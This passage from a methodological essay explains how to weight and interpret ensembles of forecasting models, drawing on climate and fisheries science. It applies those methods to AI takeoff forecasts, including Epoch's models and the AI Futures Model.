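Ducharme-Barth and Vincent describe a small ensemble of three models of blue sharks in the North Pacific. The scientists weighted the models 50%, 25% and 25% in advance, according to how plausible they judged each model's hypothesis to be. When they used only the central estimate from each model, the risk that the stock was overfished was 25%, the same as the weight on a single model. Including each model's own error raised the risk to 36%. With only one estimate per model, the risk can only be the sum of the weights on the models that cross the overfishing threshold.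 Similarly, if a forecaster runs each of three takeoff models once, at its central settings, and only one reaches the milestone in time, the estimated probability of the milestone is the weight assigned to that model.

### Scores on past predictions

A forecaster can score models without using likelihoods by comparing their central predictions with what happened. A common rule makes each model's weight inversely proportional to its average squared error. In the previous section's example, two models predicted that a capability index would rise by 18 and 15 points, and it rose by 16. The squared errors are 4 and 1, so the first model gets a weight of 20% and the second gets 80%.

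This method avoids inventing an error distribution, but it still relies on a single observation. If the index had risen by 17 points, the weights would have been 80% and 20%. A sensible compromise is to move only part of the way from equal weights to scored ones. Moving a quarter of the way gives 42.5% and 57.5% in the first case, and the forecaster can move further as more results come in.

It is also hard to decide which predictions should count. Cotra's model would score well on its forecasts of spending and the price of compute, and badly on algorithmic progress. The good scores would increase the weight on a model whose dates now look far too late, while the bad score would reduce the weight on equations that give a date around 2030 with corrected inputs. Scores are most useful for a quantity that the equations produce, rather than take as inputs, and that drives the outcome being forecast.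 Few takeoff models have published predictions of this kind yet.

Sometimes the data can't distinguish between the models. Ducharme-Barth and Vincent report that weighting the swordfish models by their fit to the data didn't change the results.

### Performance and independence in climate models

Climate researchers have a formula that combines scores with a discount for near-duplicates. Reto Knutti and colleagues published it in 2017 in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*. Before rescaling, the weight of model i is

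w_i = exp( −(D_i / σ_D)² ) / ( 1 + Σ_j exp( −(S_ij / σ_S)² ) )

where the sum covers every other model j. D_i is the distance between model i's simulation of the past and the observed climate, so the top of the fraction falls as a model fits worse. S_ij is the distance between the outputs of models i and j, so the bottom rises with each close neighbour. The constants σ_D and σ_S set how quickly the weights respond to these distances.

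Suppose three models fit the past equally well, the first two are identical, and the third is very different. The denominator is 2 for each of the first two and 1 for the third, which gives weights of 25%, 25% and 50%, so the identical pair counts as one model. If the first two instead differ by exactly σ_S, they get about 30% each and the third gets 41%.

The formula is sensitive to σ_D. A model at a distance of σ_D from the observations gets 37% of the weight of a perfect one, and halving σ_D reduces this to 2%. Researchers therefore choose σ_D with a test that treats one model as the real world. They use its simulated past to weight the other models, check whether the weighted forecast matches its simulated future, and repeat this with other models in its place.

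Lukas Brunner and colleagues applied the method to a new generation of climate models in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence* (2020). They tested it by treating the output of older models as real observations, and weighting improved the forecasts by about 17% on average. When they used actual observations, some of the models that predicted the most warming received low weights. Under very high emissions, weighting lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1°C to 3.7°C and narrowed the likely range by 13%. Under low emissions, the average fell by 0.1°C, to 1°C.

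Takeoff forecasters can't use the formula's numerator yet. Climate models all simulate the same measured quantities over the same decades, while some takeoff models don't simulate the past. Climate researchers also have reason to think that a model that exaggerates recent warming will exaggerate future warming. No comparable link is known for takeoff, where models that agree today, such as the basic research equation and the CES function, can diverge widely later.

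The pretend-world test is still worth running, since it takes only computing time. A forecaster could treat one takeoff model's path as real, use its first six months to weight the other models, and check whether the weights improve the forecast of T. They would not improve it for the power law and the A log A curve, because the two are still indistinguishable at six months.

The bottom half of the formula is more useful now, because it needs no observations. The forecaster can run every model on the same inputs and measure how far apart the resulting distributions of T are. But two models may agree because they are both right, and a discount based on outputs alone would wrongly reduce their weights. Brunner and colleagues checked that their distances grouped together models already known to share code. Many takeoff models descend from the same research equation, so a forecaster can more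 simply sort the models into families by their equations and data sources, give each family an equal weight, and divide that weight among its members.

### What to publish with the weights

For takeoff models, the most defensible starting point is to give equal weight to each model family that passes a basic check. Any departure from equal weights needs a stated reason. With any choice of weights, readers need at least the result under equal weights, a measure of how much the forecast changes under other reasonable weights, and a sentence explaining what the chosen weights mean.

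Epoch published enough detail for anyone to do this. The table applies different weights to the five models' probabilities of transformative AI.

| Weights | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff average | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Equal | 4% | 20% | 44% |
| Respondent with the lowest result | 5% | 16% | 33% |
| Respondent with the highest result | 7% | 41% | 69% |
| Staff average without Cotra's model | 5% | 11% | 24% |

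(Epoch's own figures for the staff average are 8%, 27% and 54%, probably because it fitted a smooth curve to each forecast before averaging.) The figures for 2030 hardly depend on the weights, so a reader who cares about 2030 can ignore the argument over them. The probability by 2050 ranges from 11% to 41% depending on the weights. The choice of weights would therefore settle a decision that depends on whether this probability exceeds 25%, since the staff average is above that threshold and the equal-weight average is below it.

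The judgement-based forecasts are much less sensitive to the choice of weights. Equal weights would lower their combined probability for 2050 only from 57% to about 53%, because the forecasts were close together.

A forecaster should vary the inputs as well as the weights. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Cotra's best guess was an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a conservative estimate of 2% and an aggressive one of 45%. That range is a much better guide than the anchor weights to how wrong the central forecast might be.

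Sometimes the answer varies so much between models that no average is useful. Steel describes research on whether capital punishment deters murder, in which estimates ranged from 20.9 lives saved per execution to 63.6 lives lost, depending on the model. A US National Academy of Sciences report concluded that there was no evidence for or against a deterrent effect. If one takeoff model puts the milestone at eight months and another at thirty years, and the weights are only ratings of trust, the forecaster should publish the two results separately. This advice doesn't apply to the friction scenarios, because their weights are probabilities.

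## Reading the spread of an ensemble

Suppose six takeoff models, run on the same inputs, give values of T (the time to the milestone in the running example) that average four years with a standard deviation of one year. These numbers are invented. The standard deviation measures how far the models' results lie from each other, not how far they lie from the true value of T. The six results alone therefore don't support the conclusion that T probably lies between about two and six years, though that conclusion may be right.

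Climate researchers have debated the connection between the two for about twenty years. Like takeoff forecasters, they have many models and no past case of the event they are forecasting.

### Probability, lower bound or possibility

One option is to read the spread as a probability interval. Tebaldi and Knutti (2007) explain in *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections* that a set of climate models run on the same experiments samples uncertainty about starting conditions, parameters and model structure together, which is why researchers have tried to derive probabilities from such sets.

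Getting a probability still requires an assumption about how the models relate to the truth. *Ensembles as Evidence, Not Experts*, a draft paper by Dethier that defends the practice, describes two such assumptions. If the models are random draws from a population centred on the truth, their errors tend to cancel, and the six results give a 90% interval for T of 3.2 to 4.8 years. If the truth is like one more draw from the same population, it may be as far from the average as any of the models, and the interval widens to 1.8 to 6.2 years.

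Dethier's main argument is that the variation between models indicates how uncertain their user should be, which a single model does not, so it would be a mistake to discard that information. The defence is modest, because Dethier treats the resulting distribution as evidence that scientists still have to interpret, like an instrument reading.

Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, instead treat the spread as "a lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty". Across the 408 versions of one climate model they looked at, each with different settings, the effect of doubling carbon dioxide on winter rainfall around the Mediterranean ranged from a 28% fall to a 20% rise. This range is a lower bound because researchers had tried only some of the possible settings, and more runs would probably widen it.

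Within that range, they treat each result as a possibility and attach no probability to it. If most versions cluster around one value, that may only reflect which settings the modellers chose to try. For example, a modeller can describe ice in clouds by how fast it falls or by how long it stays up. Both descriptions can produce the same simulations, but trying evenly spaced fall speeds gives a completely different distribution of results from trying evenly spaced times. The choice between ρ and the elasticity of substitution caused the same problem for the scenario probabilities.

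They also reject weights based on how well each version matches the observed climate, because all the versions match it poorly. Suppose one version misses an observation by five standard errors and another by seven. A bell-curve likelihood gives the first about 160,000 times the weight of the second, although neither is realistic.

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, explain when an ensemble can support probabilities. Weather forecasters make thousands of forecasts with the same model and can check how often each kind comes true. For a forecast of the climate in 2100, or of a takeoff, nobody can do this before the outcome arrives. Treating the share of model runs that produce an outcome as its probability then assumes that the model's structure is perfect. Varying the parameters doesn't help, because nobody knows how to put a probability distribution over all the equations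 someone might write, as they can over a parameter's values. Thompson and Smith still want experts to state how likely the real outcome is to fall outside the models' range.

For takeoff models, the lower bound is the safest of these readings, provided that every result in the range is possible. Stainforth and colleagues would exclude a model whose result depends mainly on a process it cannot represent. The fastest runs of the basic research equation may be an example, because they rely on the equation at speeds where modellers expect it to stop fitting. Removing such runs would justifiably narrow the range.

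### Why the members are not a random sample

Calculating a statistical interval from an ensemble assumes that its members were drawn at random, or approximately at random. The future emissions scenarios collected by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) are far from a random sample. *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* (Nappo, 2026) reports that the panel's working group on mitigation accepts scenarios from research teams around the world with no predetermined design. A scenario has to pass only minimal checks, such as covering key indicators and matching historical data, and any number of scenarios can come from one model.

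If one team submits 60 scenarios that rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air, and four other teams submit ten each that don't, carbon removal appears in 60% of the scenarios only because one team submitted so many. The scenarios also explore what would happen if certain policies were adopted, so even a balanced collection would not show how likely any policy is. Nappo argues that the open approach leaves parts of the uncertainty poorly covered, although it spares the panel from choosing which futures deserve attention, which could look political. A takeoff forecaster has less reason to avoid that choice and can commission or adapt a model to fill a gap.

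Selection probably affects takeoff models too. Someone who thinks AI will never speed up research much has little reason to model an intelligence explosion. The published models may therefore under-represent that view, however many there are.

The models also have a common origin. Tadepalli traces the main models of a software intelligence explosion, including Davidson and Houlden's and the AI Futures Model, to an equation Jones published in 1995. That approach treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than one of the field's leading figures. Tadepalli finds this implausible and avoids it by dividing research into tasks. But the resulting model still uses Jones's equation to turn research into progress, so it too would be wrong if ideas don't get harder to find in the way the equation describes.

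The data also overlap. Tadepalli and the AI Futures Model both rely on METR's time horizons. Epoch AI built GATE and publishes the capability index behind Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold. Its researchers also produced some of the efficiency estimates that Tadepalli uses.

The models also share contributors. Davidson worked on the Full Takeoff Model, the model with Houlden, and the network model of the whole economy. Tadepalli thanks both Davidson and Cunningham for comments. This doesn't prove that two models contain the same mistake, but people who read each other's drafts are likely to find the same assumptions natural. Stainforth and colleagues make a similar point about climate modellers, who learn from the same textbooks and work within the limits of the same generation of computers.

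Growth in algorithmic efficiency is one example of this overlap. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of Tadepalli's draws where efficiency grows slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it grows fastest. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining progress also depends partly on this growth rate, and is lower when efficiency grows faster. If estimates of this growth are too high, both results are too favourable to an explosion, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

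### How much six models are worth

The value of an extra model depends on how closely its errors follow those of the others. Suppose N models are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of c. Averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging this many independent models:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

We can think of c as the share of each model's error variance that comes from causes common to all of them, such as a shared equation or data set. With c at 0.6, six models count as 6/4, or 1.5, independent models. A seventh of the same kind raises the effective number only to 1.52, and adding more could never raise it above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

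An equally accurate model with unrelated errors is far more useful. If it joins the original six and all seven get equal weight, the effective number rises to 2.0. If the new model gets half the weight and the original six share the other half, the effective number rises to 2.4, close to the maximum of 2.5. This is a good reason to assign weights to families of models first, then divide each family's weight among its members.

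The spread also understates error because shared errors push every model in the same direction and so don't appear as disagreement. With c at 0.6, the variance between the models is on average only 40% of each model's actual error variance. The table gives 90% intervals for T based on the six results from the start of this section, assuming errors follow a bell curve.

| Correlation of errors | Effective number of models | 90% interval for T |
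|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3.2 to 4.8 years |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 to 6.2 years |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 to 6.6 years |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 to 7.2 years |

The top row assumes that the models are centred on the truth. Treating the truth as one more draw from the same population is equivalent to a correlation of 0.5. Every row uses the same six results, and those results don't show which row is right. A forecaster could estimate c only by comparing many past forecasts with their outcomes, and no such record exists for takeoff.

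Efficiency growth accounts for 45% of Tadepalli's uncertainty, which gives a very rough idea of how correlated models that share this input could be. If six models all used the same estimate of efficiency growth and depended on it to that degree, that input alone would give them a correlation of about 0.45, making them equivalent to about 1.8 independent models.

#### Does agreement count as evidence?

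If six models count as one and a half, their agreement is weak evidence. In *When Climate Models Agree*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2011) examines several arguments for trusting a prediction because today's climate models agree on it. She finds that none of them shows that the prediction is likely to be true, or even that scientists should become significantly more confident in it.

Dethier objects in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* that agreement needs very little independence to count as evidence. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of putting T under five years if T really is under five years, and a 40% chance if it isn't. One such result raises the probability that T is under five years from 50% to 64%. Six independent results would raise it to 97%, while six copies of the same model would leave it at 64%. Treating six correlated models as one and a half independent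 ones gives about 70%. This is only a rule of thumb, because the effective number of models describes the error of an average rather than the strength of evidence.

In unusual conditions, agreement between models can also count against the hypothesis they agree on. Suppose two models each have a 70% chance of forecasting a fast takeoff when takeoff is fast, and a 55% chance when it is slow. Their errors are independent if takeoff is fast, but if it is slow, they always err together because of one shared assumption. The chance that both forecast a fast takeoff is then 49% if takeoff is fast and 55% if it is slow, so their agreement should slightly lower the forecaster's confidence in a fast takeoff.

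Dethier thinks climate models are unlikely to mislead in this way, partly because researchers have tested them so thoroughly that they would probably have noticed a model that did worse than a coin toss. Takeoff models have had no comparable tests, so a forecaster can argue that each one is better than a coin toss only by appealing to the plausibility of its assumptions.

Dethier identifies another limit that applies even to good models. Agreement among models can support a hypothesis over its negation, but it rarely helps to choose between overlapping hypotheses. If all six models put T between two and six years, that is some evidence against values outside the range, but no reason to prefer "two to six years" to "two to ten years", since every result fits both. Choosing how wide an interval to publish means choosing between overlapping hypotheses, so the forecaster can't settle it by citing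 the models' agreement.

### Spread that comes from definitions

A wide spread can mislead too, because it may come from models that forecast different things. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. The 69-year gap came from the wording, and an ensemble that mixed the two questions would seem to show enormous uncertainty about AI progress.

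Definitions can differ even within one model. The forecasters behind one of the models for *AI 2027* (described in the last part of this section) had to decide what time horizon on METR's tests would correspond to a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years and a co-author chose one and a half months. That is an 80-fold difference, or a little over six doublings. If time horizons double every four months, it puts their dates about two years apart, even if they agree about how fast AI is improving.

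The thresholds reflect a real uncertainty, unlike the survey's two questions, because both forecasters were trying to identify the same ability and nobody knows what test score it corresponds to. The forecaster should therefore keep this disagreement in the ensemble as a separate question, with its own range of answers, so that readers don't mistake it for a dispute about the pace of progress. When models simply forecast different events, as with the three headline results compared earlier, the forecaster should convert the forecasts to the same event before measuring the spread.

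### Splitting the variance

Once the outputs are comparable, the forecaster can work out how much of the spread lies within members and how much between them. In climate science, both can be large. Stainforth and colleagues report that 49 runs of a single model, started from slightly different conditions, gave Mediterranean winter rainfall figures that ranged over about 17 percentage points. That variation would remain even if everyone agreed on the model.

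The formula that Karger and colleagues used to split the variance also works for the four friction scenarios. On the log scale, each scenario has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the variance within scenarios is 0.25. The mean of ln T is 1.617, and the variance between scenarios is

0.20(ln 0.5 − 1.617)² + 0.20(ln 2 − 1.617)² + 0.15(ln 6 − 1.617)² + 0.45(ln 20 − 1.617)² = 2.10

The total is 2.35, and 89% of it comes from differences between scenarios. Knowing which frictions will occur would therefore remove most of the uncertainty, while better estimates within each scenario could remove at most 11%. In the economists' growth forecasts, differences between scenarios accounted for about 5% of the total.

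The split depends on the scale. If the forecaster measures T in years rather than its logarithm, the share of uncertainty between scenarios falls to 60%. Scenario D has a median of 20 years, so its own distribution spans many years, and that variation counts as uncertainty within a scenario. The log scale suits a question about whether takeoff will take months or decades. Years suit someone who loses the same amount for each year of waiting.

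A forecaster with several models and scenarios can separate three sources of spread. Suppose two equally weighted models give these median values of T, the two scenarios are equally likely, and the standard deviation within each cell is one doubling.

| | No friction | Severe friction |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 year | 4 years |
| Model 2 | 2 years | 32 years |

Counted in doublings from one year, the four medians are 0, 2, 1 and 5. The average is 0.5 without friction and 3.5 with it, which gives a variance of 2.25 between scenarios. The models' averages are 1 and 3, which gives a variance of 1 between models. The variance of all four medians is 3.5, so 0.25 is left over. It arises because severe friction adds two doublings in one model and four in the other. Including the variance of 1 within the cells, the total is 4.5:

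| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Which scenario occurs | 50% |
| Which model is used | 22% |
| How much friction matters in each model | 6% |
| Uncertainty within each model and scenario | 22% |

This calculation needs a result in every cell. As the comparison of takeoff models showed, some models can't represent some frictions, so a real table would have gaps. The forecaster could restrict the calculation to the scenarios that every model can represent, or extend the models.

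The share of the spread that comes from differences between models depends on which models the forecaster included. Adding a close copy of Model 1 would reduce that share, even though no one had learned anything new about takeoff. The share that comes from scenarios does describe uncertainty about the world, provided that the scenario probabilities are sound.

### How climate scientists treat their ranges

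According to Thompson and Smith, the experts behind the IPCC's 2013 assessment judged that global temperature in 2100 had only about a two-thirds chance of falling within the central 90% of the climate models' results. This made the range "likely", the IPCC's term for a range with at least a 66% chance of containing the outcome. The experts therefore put the chance of an outcome outside that range at about a third, rather than the 10% implied by the models' spread.

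If temperatures followed a bell curve, an interval with a real 90% chance of containing the outcome would need to be about 1.7 times as wide as the models' own. The same factor would widen the takeoff interval from 1.8–6.2 years to 0.3–7.7 years. There is little reason to use the same factor for takeoff, however. The climate experts based their judgement on decades of work with models that simulate measured quantities, and takeoff forecasters probably have more reason to doubt their models. The method is still worth copying, because experts who use it express their distrust of the models as a number that readers can question.

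An average can also mislead, as the latest generation of climate models shows. Cal-Adapt's *Model Uncertainty* (2026), a guide to climate projections for California, describes results under one high-emissions scenario. Most models project that by the end of the century the state will be 3 to 5°C warmer than pre-industrial levels, but a few project 7 to 8°C. These hot models raise the average to about 4.7°C, near the top of the main group's range and well below their own. Cal-Adapt advises against treating this average as a best estimate for planning, because planners who rely on it alone would miss the hottest outcomes.

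Planners still have to decide whether to trust the climate models that project the most warming. Brunner and colleagues' comparison with observations suggests that some of the hottest global models overestimated it. Takeoff forecasters can't yet check their models against observations, so they have no similar reason to discard one with an extreme result. If such a model shifts the average, they should also show readers where the other results lie.

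Climate models have improved a great deal, but their spread has not shrunk across successive IPCC reports, as Jebeile and Barberousse (2021) point out in *Model spread and progress in climate modelling*. They argue that this is compatible with progress, and that independence between models matters more than a narrow spread if the aim is a better average. The same may well be true of takeoff models. If a modeller adds chip production or data to a model that left them out, the range of its forecasts may widen, which would mean that the earlier range was too narrow.

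### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, together with the models behind it. Eight months later it released the AI Futures Model, which replaced the earlier takeoff equations. Much the same people forecast the same milestone both times, so the difference between the two forecasts shows how far revising the equations can move a forecast.

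The milestone is a superhuman coder. This is an AI system as productive as a developer whose programmers are all as good as its best one, work 30 times as fast and have 30 copies each. With Lifland's median settings, one of the older models put its arrival in January 2027 if time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and in September 2028 if they grow exponentially. The new model gives December 2031. The group divided the five-year gap between the earliest and latest of these dates roughly as follows:

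| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less acceleration from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
| Experiment compute added as an input to research | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |

The changes in the top two rows account for about three years and are mostly structural. Only about 0.6 years of the total came from time horizons growing more slowly than the group's earlier settings implied.

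Part of the two-year delay in the top row came from correcting a mistake about diminishing returns. The older model implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In the basic research equation, a one-off doubling of research effort has a limited benefit. If r is 1 and efficiency normally triples every year, the doubling eventually puts efficiency about seven and a half months ahead of where it would have been. Under the older assumption, efficiency would gain an extra year's progress every year. Another part came from changing how the model estimated AI's help to researchers between the present and the milestone. The group also found a bug in the older estimate.

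Every run of the older model contained both problems, so varying its parameters could not have revealed either. The older model gave a 50% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before its median date, while the new model gives a 9% chance of arrival before that same date. Neither figure is necessarily right, but the drop shows how much uncertainty the older distribution left out.

The new model's forecasts are still sensitive to its structure. Kokotajlo's version puts the full automation of coding in 2029 if time horizons grow faster than exponentially. With exponential growth and no other changes, the date is 2034. If he also assumes the faster recent pace, with time horizons doubling about every four months, the date is 2030. He thinks disputes about how to build the model currently matter more for forecasting takeoff than evidence about its parameters.

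#### Adjustments beyond the model

Neither Lifland nor Kokotajlo adopts the model's output as his own forecast. In December 2025 they published these adjustments:

| Forecast | Model | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland: median date for full coding automation | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Lifland: superintelligence within one year of that date | 26% | 30% |
| Lifland: superintelligence within three years of that date | 43% | 60% |
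| Kokotajlo: median date for full coding automation | 2029 | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo: median date for AI that matches the best researcher | 2030 | 2031 |

Lifland moved his forecast for coding automation later mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because it doesn't model data shortages separately. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He was encouraged by an earlier adjustment, when he forecast the superhuman coder for 2030 although the older model's forecast was December 2028. The later date now looks better to him. This is weak support for moving forecasts later than the model's, since he is judging the old adjustment by a newer model and his current views rather than by what happened.

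For takeoff, however, Lifland moved the forecast in the other direction, toward a faster one. The model leaves out AI that designs and produces better chips or automates the wider economy, and the possibility that developers with abundant AI labour will switch to research that needs less compute. All of these would speed up takeoff. Lifland still expects unknown mistakes to slow it down on balance, but he thinks the omitted factors matter more.

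His adjustment mostly raises the chance of a takeoff lasting between one and three years, which goes from 17% to 30%. The chance of one lasting less than a year rises by only four points. This fits his reasoning, because automating chip production takes longer than improving software. If the feedback from software alone is too weak for a fast takeoff, better hardware could still complete a takeoff within three years.

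Kokotajlo also shifted probability towards faster takeoffs. His agreement with Lifland adds little evidence, because they built the model together and he describes their views on takeoff as similar. His caution about coding automation didn't last long, since the group's 2026 update put his median in mid-2028.

A forecaster who assumes that everything missing from a model is a friction would have lowered the 43% instead of raising it. Forecasters have to list the omitted factors separately for each outcome, because the factors a model omits can mostly slow the automation of coding while those it omits for later stages mostly speed them up.

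When takeoff starts and how long it lasts may also be connected. In 17% of all runs, successive doublings of research speed shorten at least as quickly as in the older model. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, the share is 35%. The model therefore links early automation to fast takeoff. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because a later start would give AI systems more compute to use once they can do the research. Separate ranges for the start and length would hide this disagreement, so a forecaster who needs a date for superintelligence should publish a joint forecast of both.
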